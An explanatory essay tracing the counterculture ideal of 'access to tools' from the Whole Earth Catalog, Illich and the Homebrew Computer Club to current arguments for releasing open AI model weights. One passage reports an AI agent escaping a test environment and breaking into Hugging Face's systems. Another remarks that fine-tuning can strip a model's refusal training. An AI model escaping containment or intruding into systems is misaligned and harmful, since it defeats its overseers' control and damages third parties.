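# From the Whole Earth Catalog to Open Weights: How the Ideal of Access to Tools Shaped a Debate in AI

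## What is being released, and what is the historical claim?

"Access to tools" was the motto of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a publication of the American counterculture that first appeared in 1968. The ideal is that individuals should be able to get, use and understand powerful tools without an institution's permission. In the 1970s some people in and around the counterculture applied it to computers. People who want AI companies to publish their models now argue in much the same way, and many of them appeal to that history or to related history. For example, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that more than 20 companies signed in July, opens with the open-source programmers of the 1980s. The signatories defend the publication of a model's weights.

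### What weights are

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is, mechanically, a very long calculation. Text goes in as numbers, the numbers pass through many layers of small units, and a probability comes out for every piece of text that might follow. A simple unit takes the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and puts the sum through a fixed function f:

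output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Each w sets how strongly one unit acts on the next, and b is a constant that the receiving unit adds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a weight as the strength of a connection. In everyday use, "the weights" and "parameters" both mean all of a model's learned numbers, including the b's.

No programmer chooses these numbers. Training starts from more or less random ones. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, checks the model's probabilities against what really came next, and computes an error L. Then it shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

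new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. After training on trillions of pieces of text, the model predicts well and has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning ability. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour, usually with far fewer and more carefully chosen examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, read radiology images or refuse to help with a weapon.

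The result is a file that is expensive to make and very cheap to copy. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the all-in cost of a new frontier model in the billions. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3, which fit on one ordinary hard drive. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the download is 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion parameters, a little over half a byte each.

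### What a downloader can do

Most people use AI through a closed model, which is available only through a service run by its developer or a partner. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes how this works for the user. Text goes in, a hidden procedure processes it (perhaps with several models, and with extra steps before and after), and text comes out. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are numbers, and even 2.8 trillion of them are useless without the calculation they belong to, so the same paper also requires the developer to supply the model's architecture, its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces) and enough code to run it.

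Running a model on one's own machines matters most when a hosted model refuses a request. In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with a closed model, but its safety guardrails blocked the work. They then ran an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, which also kept the sensitive data in-house, as the American Action Forum recounts in *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*.

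Closed services can also disappear. Stanford HAI reported in *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that a US export-control order forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. Access returned on 1 July, according to Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*. A copy on a customer's disk would have kept running, though Armilla notes that its owner may still depend on rented cloud machines, restricted chips and other people's security updates.

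Someone with the weights can also record what each layer computes for any input and see the full set of output probabilities, whereas a chat service may return only the finished text. This falls well short of understanding the model, because the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. James Landay, who directs Stanford HAI, also complains that a downloader "still can't see how the thing was built" or what the developer trained it on.

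Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them on the developer's machines and terms, but nobody supervises the fine-tuning of downloaded weights. Bengio and colleagues mention fine-tuning models for minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes, and warn that the same technique lets a user undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

Finally, a downloader can copy the file and pass it on. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison found seven providers already selling access to the model through the marketplace OpenRouter. Copying also makes a release irreversible. A hosting platform can delete its own copy, but the developer cannot recall the others or force the people who hold them to apply a fix.

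### From closed to fully open

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use to models whose developers publish everything and place no restrictions on use. The table shows three points on that range, with a model from 2026 for each.

| What an outsider can do | Closed: Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Open weights: Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Full release: Apertus 1.5 (Swiss public institutions) |
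|---|---|---|---|
| Run it on their own machines | No | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes, with enough hardware |
| Examine the weights and internal calculations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune it | Only if the developer offers this as a service | Yes | Yes |
| Keep and share copies | No | Yes, under the licence | Yes, under the licence |
| Trace behaviour back to the training data | No | No | Yes |

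Most releases fall in the middle column. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of the developers had published the recipe for their training data. Licences vary too. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to models if the company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over twelve months. It calls K3 "open weight" and avoids the term "open source", whose meaning in AI is still disputed.

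Apertus 1.5 comes from a project led by two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the supercomputing centre CSCS. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a release that includes the weights, snapshots of the model from earlier in its training, the training code, the data preparation procedures and the evaluation software. Anyone can also download the training datasets. Xu and colleagues concede, however, that fully open models still trail open-weight ones in performance.

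Outsiders can use the extra material for research. The non-profit institute Ai2 publishes its Olmo models in a similar way, and its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes how a team from Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and intermediate snapshots to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. The team could not have shown this with the weights alone. Cases like this support the view of Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), who call the choice between "open" and "closed" an oversimplification that the debate inherited from open source software.

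### Why institutions owned the computers

The other half of the comparison begins with the mainframe, a large central computer that served a whole organisation. Datapro's *IBM System/370 Model 145* (1970), a report on one new IBM machine, lists typical configurations at about $14,700 to $45,000 a month to rent, or about $690,000 to $2,150,000 to buy. Even the lowest of these rents came to more than $176,000 a year, which a bank, a university or an air force could pay but very few private people could.

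Time-sharing let many people use one such machine at once. Each sat at a terminal, often connected by phone line, and worked on a central computer that someone else owned. As the Computer History Museum explains in *The Virtues of Sharing*, most jobs are small and a computer works much faster than a person can respond, so it could switch between users quickly enough that each seemed to have it to themselves. Fernando Corbató's group at MIT built an early system of this kind on a modified IBM mainframe in the early 1960s. Time-sharing gave many more people the use of a computer but no control over it, because its owner decided who got an account and on what terms.

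The microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on a single chip, lowered the price of computers. Intel began selling one in 1971, and by 1975 such chips were cheap enough for amateurs to build small computers around them at home.

### The story people tell

The historical claim is usually that computers once belonged to institutions, individuals got hold of them, and AI should go the same way. In *Software is Changing (Again)*, a talk from June 2025, Andrej Karpathy compared the present to the 1960s, because computing for language models is so expensive that it has to sit in central data centres, users share it over a network, and the equivalent of the personal computer has yet to arrive. Ahn (2026), in *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, expects it to arrive as smaller models and better chips move much of AI's everyday work onto phones and laptops, but thinks that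 training the large models will stay centralised.

Ahn makes a forecast, whereas Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by an AI safety researcher, uses the same history to demand that no single company, government or AI system have a monopoly on intelligence. It adds that people can still choose to prevent one. Such a demand can be justified even when the trend runs the other way, while a forecast can come true without anybody campaigning for it.

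Ahn and the blogger also disagree, without quite noticing it, about what led to the personal computer. Ahn credits advances in microprocessors, memory and software design. The blogger credits the Californian "hardware hackers" of the 1970s, a movement that disliked the establishment, loved technology and wanted small, cheap machines as instruments of liberation. In the blogger's account, they led the way to the Apple II. The difference matters to supporters of open AI, who should mainly watch hardware prices if cheap chips were the main cause, but have a campaign to imitate if the hackers were.

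### Lineage and analogy

The story combines two claims that need different evidence. The first, about lineage, is that today's advocates hold the ideal because earlier groups passed it to them. The second, an analogy, is that AI today resembles the computing of those groups' time in the ways that mattered, so similar causes should have similar effects.

A claim of lineage is a historical claim, and good evidence for it would be a person who belonged to both groups, a text that one group wrote and the other demonstrably read, or an institution that lasted from one period into the next. Davis (2026) comes close to such a claim in *Will the AI revolution be democratized?*, which hopes that AI can "reclaim these traditions" of communal software. Shared wording is weaker evidence, because a phrase can change meaning as it spreads. According to Steven Levy's book *Hackers*, Richard Brautigan's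 1967 poem about people "all watched over by machines of loving grace" inspired the hardware hackers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used "Machines of Loving Grace" as the title of an essay on what powerful AI might do for humanity. The Windows on Theory post compares the two. The politics attached to the phrase nearly reversed. The hackers wanted computing power spread among many small machines, whereas Amodei's essay includes, as one uncertain possibility, an economy in which AI systems decide how to distribute resources to people.

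To support the analogy, the evidence has to show that what put computers into private hands, such as a steep fall in cost, is also at work in AI, and that the results people value in the first case would follow in the second. It doesn't matter what anyone read. The evidence so far is mixed. The largest models keep growing, but Raffel, in *Small personalized language models as a meaningful step*, points to an open-weight model, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, that runs at useful speed on a MacBook Pro and scores about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a well-regarded closed model, on one composite index.

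Anyone who argues by analogy should also explain why they chose one precedent over another. Konwinski prefers the internet. In this account, it stayed open because particular people made particular decisions about its protocols, and cheap hardware played little part. A reader who starts from the internet will look for quite different causes of openness in AI.

The claim of lineage and the claim of analogy can each be true without the other. The Windows on Theory post takes the hackers' ideal from Levy's book and names the book, which makes the post a small but documented piece of lineage. Yet it rejects the analogy on the point that mattered most in the 1970s, because AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres. Conversely, if Ahn's forecast came true and everyone could run a first-rate model on a phone in a few years because chips had become cheap enough, the analogy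 would hold rather well, even if no engineer at Moonshot or Alibaba had ever opened the *Whole Earth Catalog*.

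## What did "access to tools" mean, and how did it reach computing?

Stewart Brand, a Stanford biology graduate who had moved in San Francisco's psychedelic circles, published the first *Whole Earth Catalog* in the fall of 1968 with "access to tools" on the cover. It resembled a mail-order catalogue, and an entry usually had a review, extracts, a price and an address to write to. Its contents included tipis, beekeeping, kerosene lamps, self-hypnosis, Norbert Wiener's writing on cybernetics, and a Hewlett-Packard desk calculator that the contents page lists as a computer. Between 1968 and 1972 the Catalog reached millions of readers and won a National Book Award, according to UNLV's *Thing makers, tool freaks and prototypers*.

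Brand's statement of purpose begins: "We are as gods and might as well get used to it." Government, big business, formal education and the church, he went on, exercise power from a distance, and their faults had grown large enough to hide what they had achieved. In response, individuals were developing a personal kind of power, to educate themselves, find their own inspiration, shape their surroundings and share the adventure with anyone interested. The Catalog would look for tools that helped. The staff listed an item if they judged it

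1. useful as a tool,
2. relevant to independent education,
3. of high quality or low cost,
4. not yet common knowledge, and
5. easy to get by mail.

By the spring of 1970 they had dropped the fourth condition, and Brand had changed his opening line to "get good at it" (*Whole Earth Catalog*, 1970).

In the Catalog, "access" mostly meant information. Everything it listed was already on sale somewhere, and Brand's staff told readers what existed, whether it was any good and where to buy it. They did not ask manufacturers to give products away or publish how they made them, so they asked for much less than people now ask of AI companies.

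### Tools before politics

Brand credited the whole idea to Buckminster Fuller, the designer of the geodesic dome, and gave him the Catalog's opening pages. In one extract there, Fuller describes noticing in the 1920s that the authorities responded to car crashes by trying to reform drivers with warning signs and more traffic police, which worked on relatively few of them. He preferred to prevent crashes by design, with lane dividers, cloverleaf junctions, banked curves and automatic lights. His rule was "Reshape environment; don't try to reshape man." In another extract, he applies the same thinking to society. Fuller thought industry had already produced enough wealth that nobody needed to "earn a living", but that political reform could not make people see it. He believed they would abandon their obsolete games only when more interesting ones came along.

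In a later recollection quoted in Engler's *Birthplace of Personal Computing*, Brand contrasted the Catalog with the New Left, the student movement that opposed the Vietnam War. The New Left wanted political power, which Brand called "referred" power because someone else exercises it. The Catalog "eschewed politics" and offered "grassroots direct power—tools and skills". The historian Fred Turner calls people who thought this way the New Communalists, the part of the counterculture that sought change through communes, consciousness and small-scale technology instead of party politics.

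Fuller's argument that design can do the work of politics applies better to a kerosene lamp than to a road. Anyone can buy a lamp, but a government has to plan and pay for a highway divider, which is Fuller's best example. Computers in 1968 were more like the road, since the machines that interested Brand belonged to universities and research institutes, and the Defense Department often paid for them.

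### How Brand met the computer

On 9 December 1968 the engineer Douglas Engelbart gave a ninety-minute demonstration in San Francisco of a system with a mouse, on-screen windows, teleconferencing and shared editing. Brand ran a camera. Histories of personal computing have emphasized his role, including one by the journalist John Markoff, who later wrote Brand's biography and changed his mind. In an interview with the Long Now Foundation (2022), Markoff calls Brand "a bit player" at the event. The demonstration can't be the source of the motto "access to tools", because the first Catalog had already appeared that fall.

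Markoff thinks Engelbart influenced the motto earlier, and concludes that "access to tools" came from him as well as Fuller. A journal that Brand kept in the summer of 1967, and later forgot about, contains a plan for an electronic network that Markoff traces to Engelbart. Brand was also giving talks about Engelbart's system, and over dinners Engelbart explained to him how fast computing power would grow. A journal from the time is better evidence than a fifty-year-old memory. But the journal, as Markoff describes it, shows an interest in Engelbart's machine, and Brand names only Fuller when people ask him about the phrase.

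The link through Bob Albrecht is easier to document. The Catalog's publisher was the Portola Institute, a non-profit educational foundation in Menlo Park, where Albrecht ran a computer education programme for schoolchildren. In 1972 he started the People's Computer Company, whose newsletter opened with the complaint that "Computers are mostly used against people instead of for people". It gave readers programs to type in, help with simple programming languages and general advice. Engler adds that the group took computers into libraries, elementary schools and retirement homes. The same institution therefore housed both the Catalog and the man who brought computing to the Catalog's public, which supports the claim of a lineage between the two.

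Brand took the idea to a large audience on 7 December 1972, in *Rolling Stone*. *Spacewar* (Brand, 1972) begins, "Ready or not, computers are coming to the people," and he calls this perhaps the best news since psychedelics. Spacewar was a game in which players steered spaceships around a star and fired torpedoes at each other. Steve Russell and other young programmers had written it at MIT about ten years earlier, on a new computer that Russell said was "just sitting there". The game spread to research centres across the country. Brand held a tournament at Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, with free beer and a first prize of a year's subscription to *Rolling Stone*.

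Brand treats the game as a forecast of how computers would be used. Nobody in charge had planned it. It responded instantly, and players rewrote it to add space mines or a risky escape into hyperspace. It ran best on a machine that one group had to itself, because on a time-shared computer it disrupted everyone else's work. Brand argues more generally that cost and size had kept computers with rich and powerful institutions, which naturally developed them for bookkeeping, sorting and control. He thought nobody would learn what else computers were good for until other people had them. "When computers become available to everybody, the hackers take over," he wrote. By hackers he meant programmers who stayed up all night for the love of it.

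Brand found the same outlook at Xerox PARC, the company's research centre in Palo Alto, where he thought the work was heading towards "maximum computer power in the hands of every individual who wants it". Alan Kay was designing the Dynabook there, a portable computer for children that was to cost under $500. Kay had presented the idea in August 1972 in *A Personal Computer for Children of All Ages*. He liked to ask, after the educator Seymour Papert, whether the computer should program the child or the child should program the computer. Brand described the Dynabook as about the size, shape and diversity of an electric *Whole Earth Catalog*. The comparison suggests that he saw Kay's machine as a successor to his Catalog, though it doesn't show whether Kay agreed.

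The article ends with an appendix called "Access to Computers", which is the Catalog's motto with one word changed. It also follows the Catalog's method, even listing addresses. It advised readers in 1972 to try to talk their way into using a university or business machine at night, or to "con" their school into buying one. The cheapest system on Albrecht's list of school computers cost about $7,000.

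### A computer for the neighbourhood

A few activists in San Francisco had already got a large computer of their own. Pam Hart had been a programmer at Berkeley and found the work disillusioning. During the 1970 protests against the invasion of Cambodia, she and others wrote a program to coordinate the demonstrations on campus. Then four of them moved into a warehouse commune called Project One and founded Resource One to give the city's volunteer groups a shared database. By Hart's account, which Brand quotes, they tried borrowing, stealing and buying computer time but couldn't afford enough of it, so they telephoned everyone in San Francisco who had anything to do with computers. The company Transamerica had three XDS 940s in a warehouse, which had cost $300,000 each when new, and gave them one. It arrived in April 1972, and when they began installing it in June, they had it running in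 three days. Peter Deutsch of Xerox got the operating system working.

Part of Resource One's money came from the $20,000 that Brand had given the crowd at the party marking the Catalog's closure. The group had borrowed $8,000 of it. Brand, who was reporting on the group, comments, "News to me." The group wanted to keep statistics for the city's free clinics at no charge, billing only the health centres that could pay, and to analyse the government's property-tax and census records. Ten people ran it by consensus. Hart said the public was less curious about how to use computers than about "how they're used against them".

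Lee Felsenstein came to the project from the same politics. His parents had been Communists, the police had arrested him in Berkeley's Free Speech Movement in 1964, and he had spent years looking for a medium that would preserve the openness of that time. In the Computer History Museum's *Lee Felsenstein Oral History* (2008), he recalls the "switchboards" of the late 1960s, telephone referral services that volunteers ran from piles of index cards. The cards had no filing system anyone else could follow, and the volunteers burned out and left. Around 1970, his employer sent him on a four-day programming course. The instructors mentioned that their terminals had just switched from a computer in Los Angeles to one in Kansas City, and that putting three asterisks before a file's name let everyone on the system read it. Felsenstein saw that a network could do the switchboards' job by letting people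 anywhere leave messages for each other without an editor.

The result was Community Memory. The group put a public terminal in Leopold's Records, a shop in Berkeley, and later added others in places such as the Mission branch library in San Francisco. Anyone could read what others had posted and add an advertisement, a poem or an opinion, with or without a name. Scholz describes the first terminal as a teletype, a kind of electric typewriter, connected to the central computer by a modem at 110 baud, or roughly ten characters a second.

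This was still time-sharing, but the computer now belonged to a collective that wanted the public's messages, rather than to a bank or a university. Users had access only as long as the collective kept it running.

Hart and Felsenstein, whom Brand admired in 1972 for bringing computing to the public, had come out of the Berkeley protests and wanted computers partly for political organising. In the recollection that Engler quotes, Brand says that the New Left resisted personal computers. Perhaps much of it did, but Hart and Felsenstein were exceptions.

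### Understanding the machine

Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", self-published *Computer Lib* in 1974. He told readers on its cover that they "can and must understand computers now". Dechow and Struppa describe the volume as two books bound back to back, upside down to each other, each with its own front cover. The other half, *Dream Machines*, is about computers as a medium for writing, pictures and film.

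Nelson attacked what he called cybercrud, the practice of using computers, or talk about computers, to put things over on people. For example, a clerk might tell a customer that the computer requires a form to look a certain way. Nelson replied that somebody had programmed the computer to require that and could program it differently. A customer could use this knowledge without owning or touching a computer. He wanted ordinary people to stop accepting "the computer doesn't work that way" from the experts, whom he called a priesthood, with IBM at its head.

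Nelson did expect people to own computers. In an earlier essay, *The crafting of media* (1970), he predicted that small, good computers would cost a few hundred dollars, or a thousand at most, within the decade, which was about right. He thought people would then stop asking how to cope with a sinister, demanding object and start asking "what is the grooviest way to use this thing?" But lower prices alone would not end cybercrud, because a person can own a computer and still believe whatever its maker says it can't do.

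### Illich's test, and his limits

Ivan Illich, who worked outside computing, gave the most careful account of what makes a tool good. He was a Catholic priest who directed a research centre in Cuernavaca, Mexico. After the Vatican banned the centre, he withdrew from Church service and began criticising schools, medicine and law, as Cayley recounts in *Ivan Illich*.

In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich (1973) uses "tool" for anything people design for a purpose, including drills, factories, school curricula and marriage laws. He argues that large systems of tools tend to pass two turning points. At the first, new knowledge solves a clear problem and anyone can measure the benefit. He dates this point in medicine to about 1913, when a trained doctor's treatment became more likely than not to work for a patient with a standard disease. After the second, further expansion does more harm than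 good, while a profession that sets its own standards continues to report progress. He dates medicine's second turning point to the mid-1950s.

Illich describes how the Mexican government linked villages by dirt roads in the 1930s. Slow, tough trucks carried people on wooden benches with their goods beside them, so a peasant could take his pig to market. After 1945 the money went into highways between a few big centres. The peasant now sold his pig to a trucker and paid taxes for roads that other people used. In two large states, Illich reports, fewer than one person in a hundred travelled more than fifteen miles in any single hour of 1970.

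A tool that serves its user he calls convivial, in a technical sense that has little to do with parties. It meets these conditions:

- Anybody can use it easily, as much or as little as they like.
- The user decides what to use it for.
- One person's use leaves others equally free to use it.
- The user needs no certificate.
- Nobody is obliged to use it.
- The user can express something of their own through it.

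The telephone is convivial by this test, because anyone with a coin can call whoever they like and no official can decide what they say. Yet a telephone system is complicated, and a central organisation has to run it. Illich says that the difference between convivial and manipulative tools does not depend on how advanced they are. Institutions can also stop a tool from being convivial, for instance by reserving the dentist's drill for licence holders or by building cars that nobody can mend with ordinary pliers and screwdrivers.

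Unlike Brand and Fuller, Illich argued that some tools are destructive "no matter who owns them", whether the owner is the Mafia, the state or a workers' commune. Wider access doesn't remove the harm, because it comes from what the tool does to everyone once a society has arranged itself around it. His first example was the network of multilane highways, which Fuller had wanted to perfect with dividers and cloverleafs. Both men preferred redesigning tools to improving human character, but Fuller thought good design made politics unnecessary, whereas Illich wanted the design of tools to be decided politically. Citizens, not experts, would agree on particular limits and revise them as they learned. He did not want to ban every tool that fails the test. Trains must run on tracks, and a convivial society could keep some schools and even television, provided that people had enough alternatives.

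Illich's test for a convivial tool is much clearer than his account of when a tool has become destructive. He concedes that society has no quantitative standard for measuring the loneliness, illusion and prolonged suffering he blames on medicine, so a doctor who disputes the second turning point has no figures to check. He also sometimes claimed more than his evidence supported. He wrote that the failure of the green revolution guaranteed that feeding the hungry would increase starvation by 1985, which did not happen. But the question he raised doesn't depend on his being right about hospitals. If a tool does damage in proportion to how many people have it, distributing more copies makes things worse.

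### Felsenstein's rule

Illich's book mentions computers only a few times, mostly critically. One feeds data to a jet pilot who has become a mere operator, and others tie up telephone lines that people need. It was Felsenstein who applied conviviality to computers. Illich gave him a way to think about the hardware but not the motive, since Felsenstein already had his idea for a public network by 1970.

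Felsenstein had designed a modem for Community Memory that cost less than $100, but the terminal it plugged into cost $1,500, and terminals in public places broke down. In response, he published a design in 1974 called *The Tom Swift Terminal*, after the boy inventor in a series of children's books, and subtitled "A Convivial Cybernetic Device". The design put the display circuits on one board with 1,024 bytes of memory, enough for a page of text on a video monitor. In a long section on convivial design, the manual gave the rule that a device's usefulness to society is inversely proportional to its complexity, so designers should keep it simple and leave it open to additions.

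*Report on the Status of the Tom Swift Terminal Design* (1976) shows the connection with repair. Felsenstein wanted to draw in amateurs who would otherwise have no reason to touch computer hardware, and he meant this to solve Community Memory's reliability problem. If only a trained technician could repair the terminals, a neighbourhood network would depend on one busy person, whereas users who understood the board well enough to fix it could maintain the terminal at their own site.

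Felsenstein had learned in 1964 how much depends on the technician. One night at the Free Speech Movement's headquarters, somebody burst in with a false report that police had surrounded the campus, and told him to make a police radio at once. He couldn't, because the police had moved to frequencies that an ordinary set would not pick up. He realised that the clever graduate students in charge had no idea what was possible, and that someone like him had to build things before anyone asked. "And in doing so, I would define their possibilities," he told his interviewer. This gives the engineer a lot of power over everyone else, which was Illich's objection to industrial tools, but users regain some of that power when they can alter the machine.

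The rule is too strong as a general law, and Illich's example of the telephone disproves it. It makes more sense as advice about equipment that has to keep working in a record shop. It also didn't lead straight to a working machine, since nobody had assembled a Tom Swift Terminal by 1975. But parts of the design soon went into an accessory for the Altair, the first popular hobby computer.

### Four demands under one motto

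By 1974, then, people who would all have approved of "access to tools" were asking for at least four things.

| Strand | What people should be able to do | Must they own the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual self-reliance (Brand) | Get a powerful tool and use it for their own ends | Ideally |
| Understanding the machine (Nelson) | Know enough to challenge the experts | No |
| Community use (Resource One) | Share a machine whose operators serve the neighbourhood | No, a group can own it |
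| Limits on tools (Illich) | Decide together which tools to restrict | No, and owning some tools makes matters worse |

One machine could satisfy several of these demands. If Felsenstein's terminal had worked as planned, a neighbourhood could have shared, understood and repaired it. But the demands can also conflict. A cheap computer in a sealed case would please a Catalog reader who only wanted to get some work done, but Nelson would object that its owner had no idea what went on inside. Community Memory let Berkeley residents use a machine that few of them could have bought or explained. The sharpest conflict is between Brand and Illich. Brand trusted that many modest computers, used by many people, would repair the havoc done by a few big ones. Illich thought a society first had to ask what kind of tool it was dealing with, and that it should have less of some kinds.

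### Brand as go-between

Brand's strand became the best known of the four, and Turner (2006), in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, offers an explanation. In the early 1960s Americans saw computers as bleak instruments of the cold war, but by the 1990s many saw them as a means of personal liberation and the basis of a new kind of community. Turner argues that Brand and the network of people around his publications, not the machines alone, brought about this change over thirty years by connecting the San Francisco counterculture with the engineers of what became Silicon Valley. The association made the engineers look like rebels and let the counterculture claim a part in the most advanced technology of the day.

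*Spacewar*, Brand's article for a rock magazine, makes military-funded computing research sound like part of the counterculture, even in the middle of the Vietnam War. Brand tells readers that half or more of computer scientists are "heads", meaning drug users, and points out their long hair, the Tolkien names on their doors and their antiwar posters. He then praises the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which had funded much of this work, as a rare government success. In 1963 ARPA put some $5–8 million into a computing programme, whose budget later doubled, with little attention from Congress. Kay told Brand that ARPA had funded 90 percent of the good things in computer science, and described its method as finding good people, giving them a lot of money and stepping back.

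Brand quotes one skeptic, Steve Baer, who designed domes and solar equipment in New Mexico. Baer said he felt nervous whenever he thought of the Xerox building, and that most of the evil he knew of had come out of ivory towers like it.

Markoff accepts only part of Turner's account. He mainly objects to the large role Turner gives the WELL in the late 1980s. Brand helped start this online community and later left it in disappointment. Markoff, who was a member, thinks the internet's libertarian culture came more from Usenet, a much wider network of discussion groups. His research on the years up to 1974 somewhat supports Turner, since it describes Brand promoting Engelbart's work to outsiders before the Catalog existed.

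Turner explains how computers acquired a new meaning better than he explains how people got access to them. Hart found a computer by phoning around San Francisco, and Felsenstein's wish for a network without editors went back to the Free Speech Movement. Neither needed Brand to tell them that computers could be tools for the people, although some of his money helped pay for a computer.

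## How much did the first hobby computers owe to the counterculture?

The Altair 8800, made by a small company called MITS in Albuquerque, New Mexico, created a market for Felsenstein's circuits. It appeared on the cover of *Popular Electronics* in January 1975, and MITS sold it by mail as a kit for a little under $400. It had Intel's 8080 microprocessor and 256 bytes of memory, a quarter of what Felsenstein had allowed for one page of text. Switching off the power erased whatever program was in memory. The kit came without a keyboard or screen, so the owner soldered it together, entered programs one byte at a time with switches on the front panel, and read the results from a row of red lights.

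The $400 Altair was a real computer, but it could do almost nothing on its own. In July 1975 the newsletter of the Homebrew Computer Club (1975), a group of Bay Area hobbyists, listed a 4,096-byte memory kit for the Altair at $225 and a new teletype at $969. With those two additions a system cost about $1,600. The club's librarian, Gordon French, told a local reporter that the average hobbyist spent $1,000 to $1,500 (Noguchi, 1976, *Breaking 'bytes' and 'bits' together*). Buyers needed nobody's permission, and even $1,600 was less than a quarter of the price of the cheapest system on Bob Albrecht's list of school computers three years earlier.

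### Fred Moore's club

The Homebrew Computer Club first met on 5 March 1975 in French's garage in Menlo Park. French and Fred Moore had invited anyone who was building a computer or terminal, or buying time on a time-sharing service, and 32 people came. According to the club's first newsletter, six of them already had a home-made computer running. Several others were waiting for an Altair. MITS had shipped about 1,500 by then, but was so far behind on orders that it had no add-ons to sell. As the meeting broke up, one member asked who could use a spare microprocessor and gave it away.

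Moore was a protester before he came to computers. According to *The Hobby Computer Culture*, an essay on the Technics History blog, he went on hunger strike at Berkeley in 1959 against compulsory military training for students, and later resisted the draft. He also took home money from the *Whole Earth Catalog*'s closing party, some of which went to Resource One. Turner adds that many of the club's early members came from a list Moore had compiled of people who had asked about Albrecht's public computer centre. Moore is therefore a documented link between the Catalog's circle and the hobbyists.

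The wording of Moore's newsletters suggests a link too. In April 1975 he told members of the Homebrew Computer Club that its function was to "facilitate our access to each other and the micro-world out there". In July he wanted "more decentralized clubs to help the little guy". His fullest statement is Moore (1975), a June editorial in *Homebrew Computer Club Newsletter*, where he argued that the big companies had missed the home market because they were busy selling overpriced machines to each other, the government and the military. He welcomed the Altair because it would bring in competitors and push prices down, as had just happened with pocket calculators, and because it would encourage people to form clubs. He also hoped it would "demystify" computers, so that the public would understand that humans were responsible for the programming. Ted Nelson had made much the same point about cybercrud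 the year before.

The members of the Homebrew Computer Club mostly wanted parts and advice. When Moore asked what the club should do, they requested bulk discounts, circuit diagrams, a shared workbench and an explanation of how ones and zeros got through the processor. They planned to use their machines for model railways, tax returns, astronomy and sail-making. One wished that fewer "small business men" were trying to make a few dollars, but another, Robert Marsh, owned the company that sold the $225 memory kit. A few did share Moore's outlook. Steve Dompier wanted to use his Altair to feed messages to Community Memory and to improve the public image of computers. But when Moore tried to interest the club in helping disabled people or protesting against nuclear weapons, most members kept their focus on hardware. Most of the club's growth came after he left for Washington in August 1975,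 as attendance rose from nearly 100 to more than 250 by the following March.

Illich's ideas reached the club through Felsenstein. In a talk on 11 June 1975, he said that a public terminal had to pass "a spilled coke test" and proposed that each place with a terminal become a little computer club that looked after it. He called such a device "convivial", and the printed version of the talk includes a note recommending Illich's book.

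In Engler's account, Steve Wozniak, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, was so taken with the first meeting that he designed the Apple I. He and Steve Jobs finished the circuit board in March 1976, according to a timeline in *Programming & The PC Revolution* (2001), from the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's. Jobs admired the *Whole Earth Catalog* and in 2005 compared it to Google. The link from the Catalog to Apple is therefore fairly short and well documented, but it doesn't show that the personal computer in general had the same origin.

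### Did we owe it all to the hippies?

The best-known argument that the first hobby computers owed much to the counterculture is Stewart Brand's 1995 essay for Time, *We Owe It All to the Hippies*. Brand claims that the counterculture's scorn for centralised authority provided the philosophical foundations of the "entire personal-computer revolution". He concedes that most of his generation scorned computers too, and credits "a tiny contingent" who became hackers, so the headline overstates his argument. But he goes further in a later passage, which the blog Afflictor reproduces, writing that a second generation of hackers "invented and manufactured the personal computer" in the late 1970s, and that they were "hard-core counterculture types" like Steve Jobs.

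The dates contradict Brand's story, since MITS had shipped well over a thousand Altairs a year before Wozniak and Jobs finished their first circuit board. *Interactive Computing*, another essay in the Technics History series, credits the Altair to Ed Roberts, an Air Force veteran who ran MITS, and Les Solomon, a hobby-magazine editor in New York. Neither was a hippie or had anything to do with the radical left. The series concludes that countercultural figures were not necessary to the explosion of interest in personal computers that followed. It also denies that they were sufficient, because Brand's story explains only who supplied the machines, not why thousands of people across the country wanted one.

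Those people were not all in California. In February 1976 the Homebrew Computer Club printed a partial list of eleven hobbyist clubs, including itself, and seven were in other states, among them New Jersey, Ohio, Colorado and Texas. The Chicago club had drawn several hundred people to its first meeting the previous summer. *BYTE*, the leading magazine, came from a small town in New Hampshire, and its editor was a devotee of Ayn Rand. When *BYTE* surveyed its readers in late 1976, 72 percent had at least a bachelor's degree and 99 percent were men. Their median income was $20,000, or about $123,000 in 2025 dollars.

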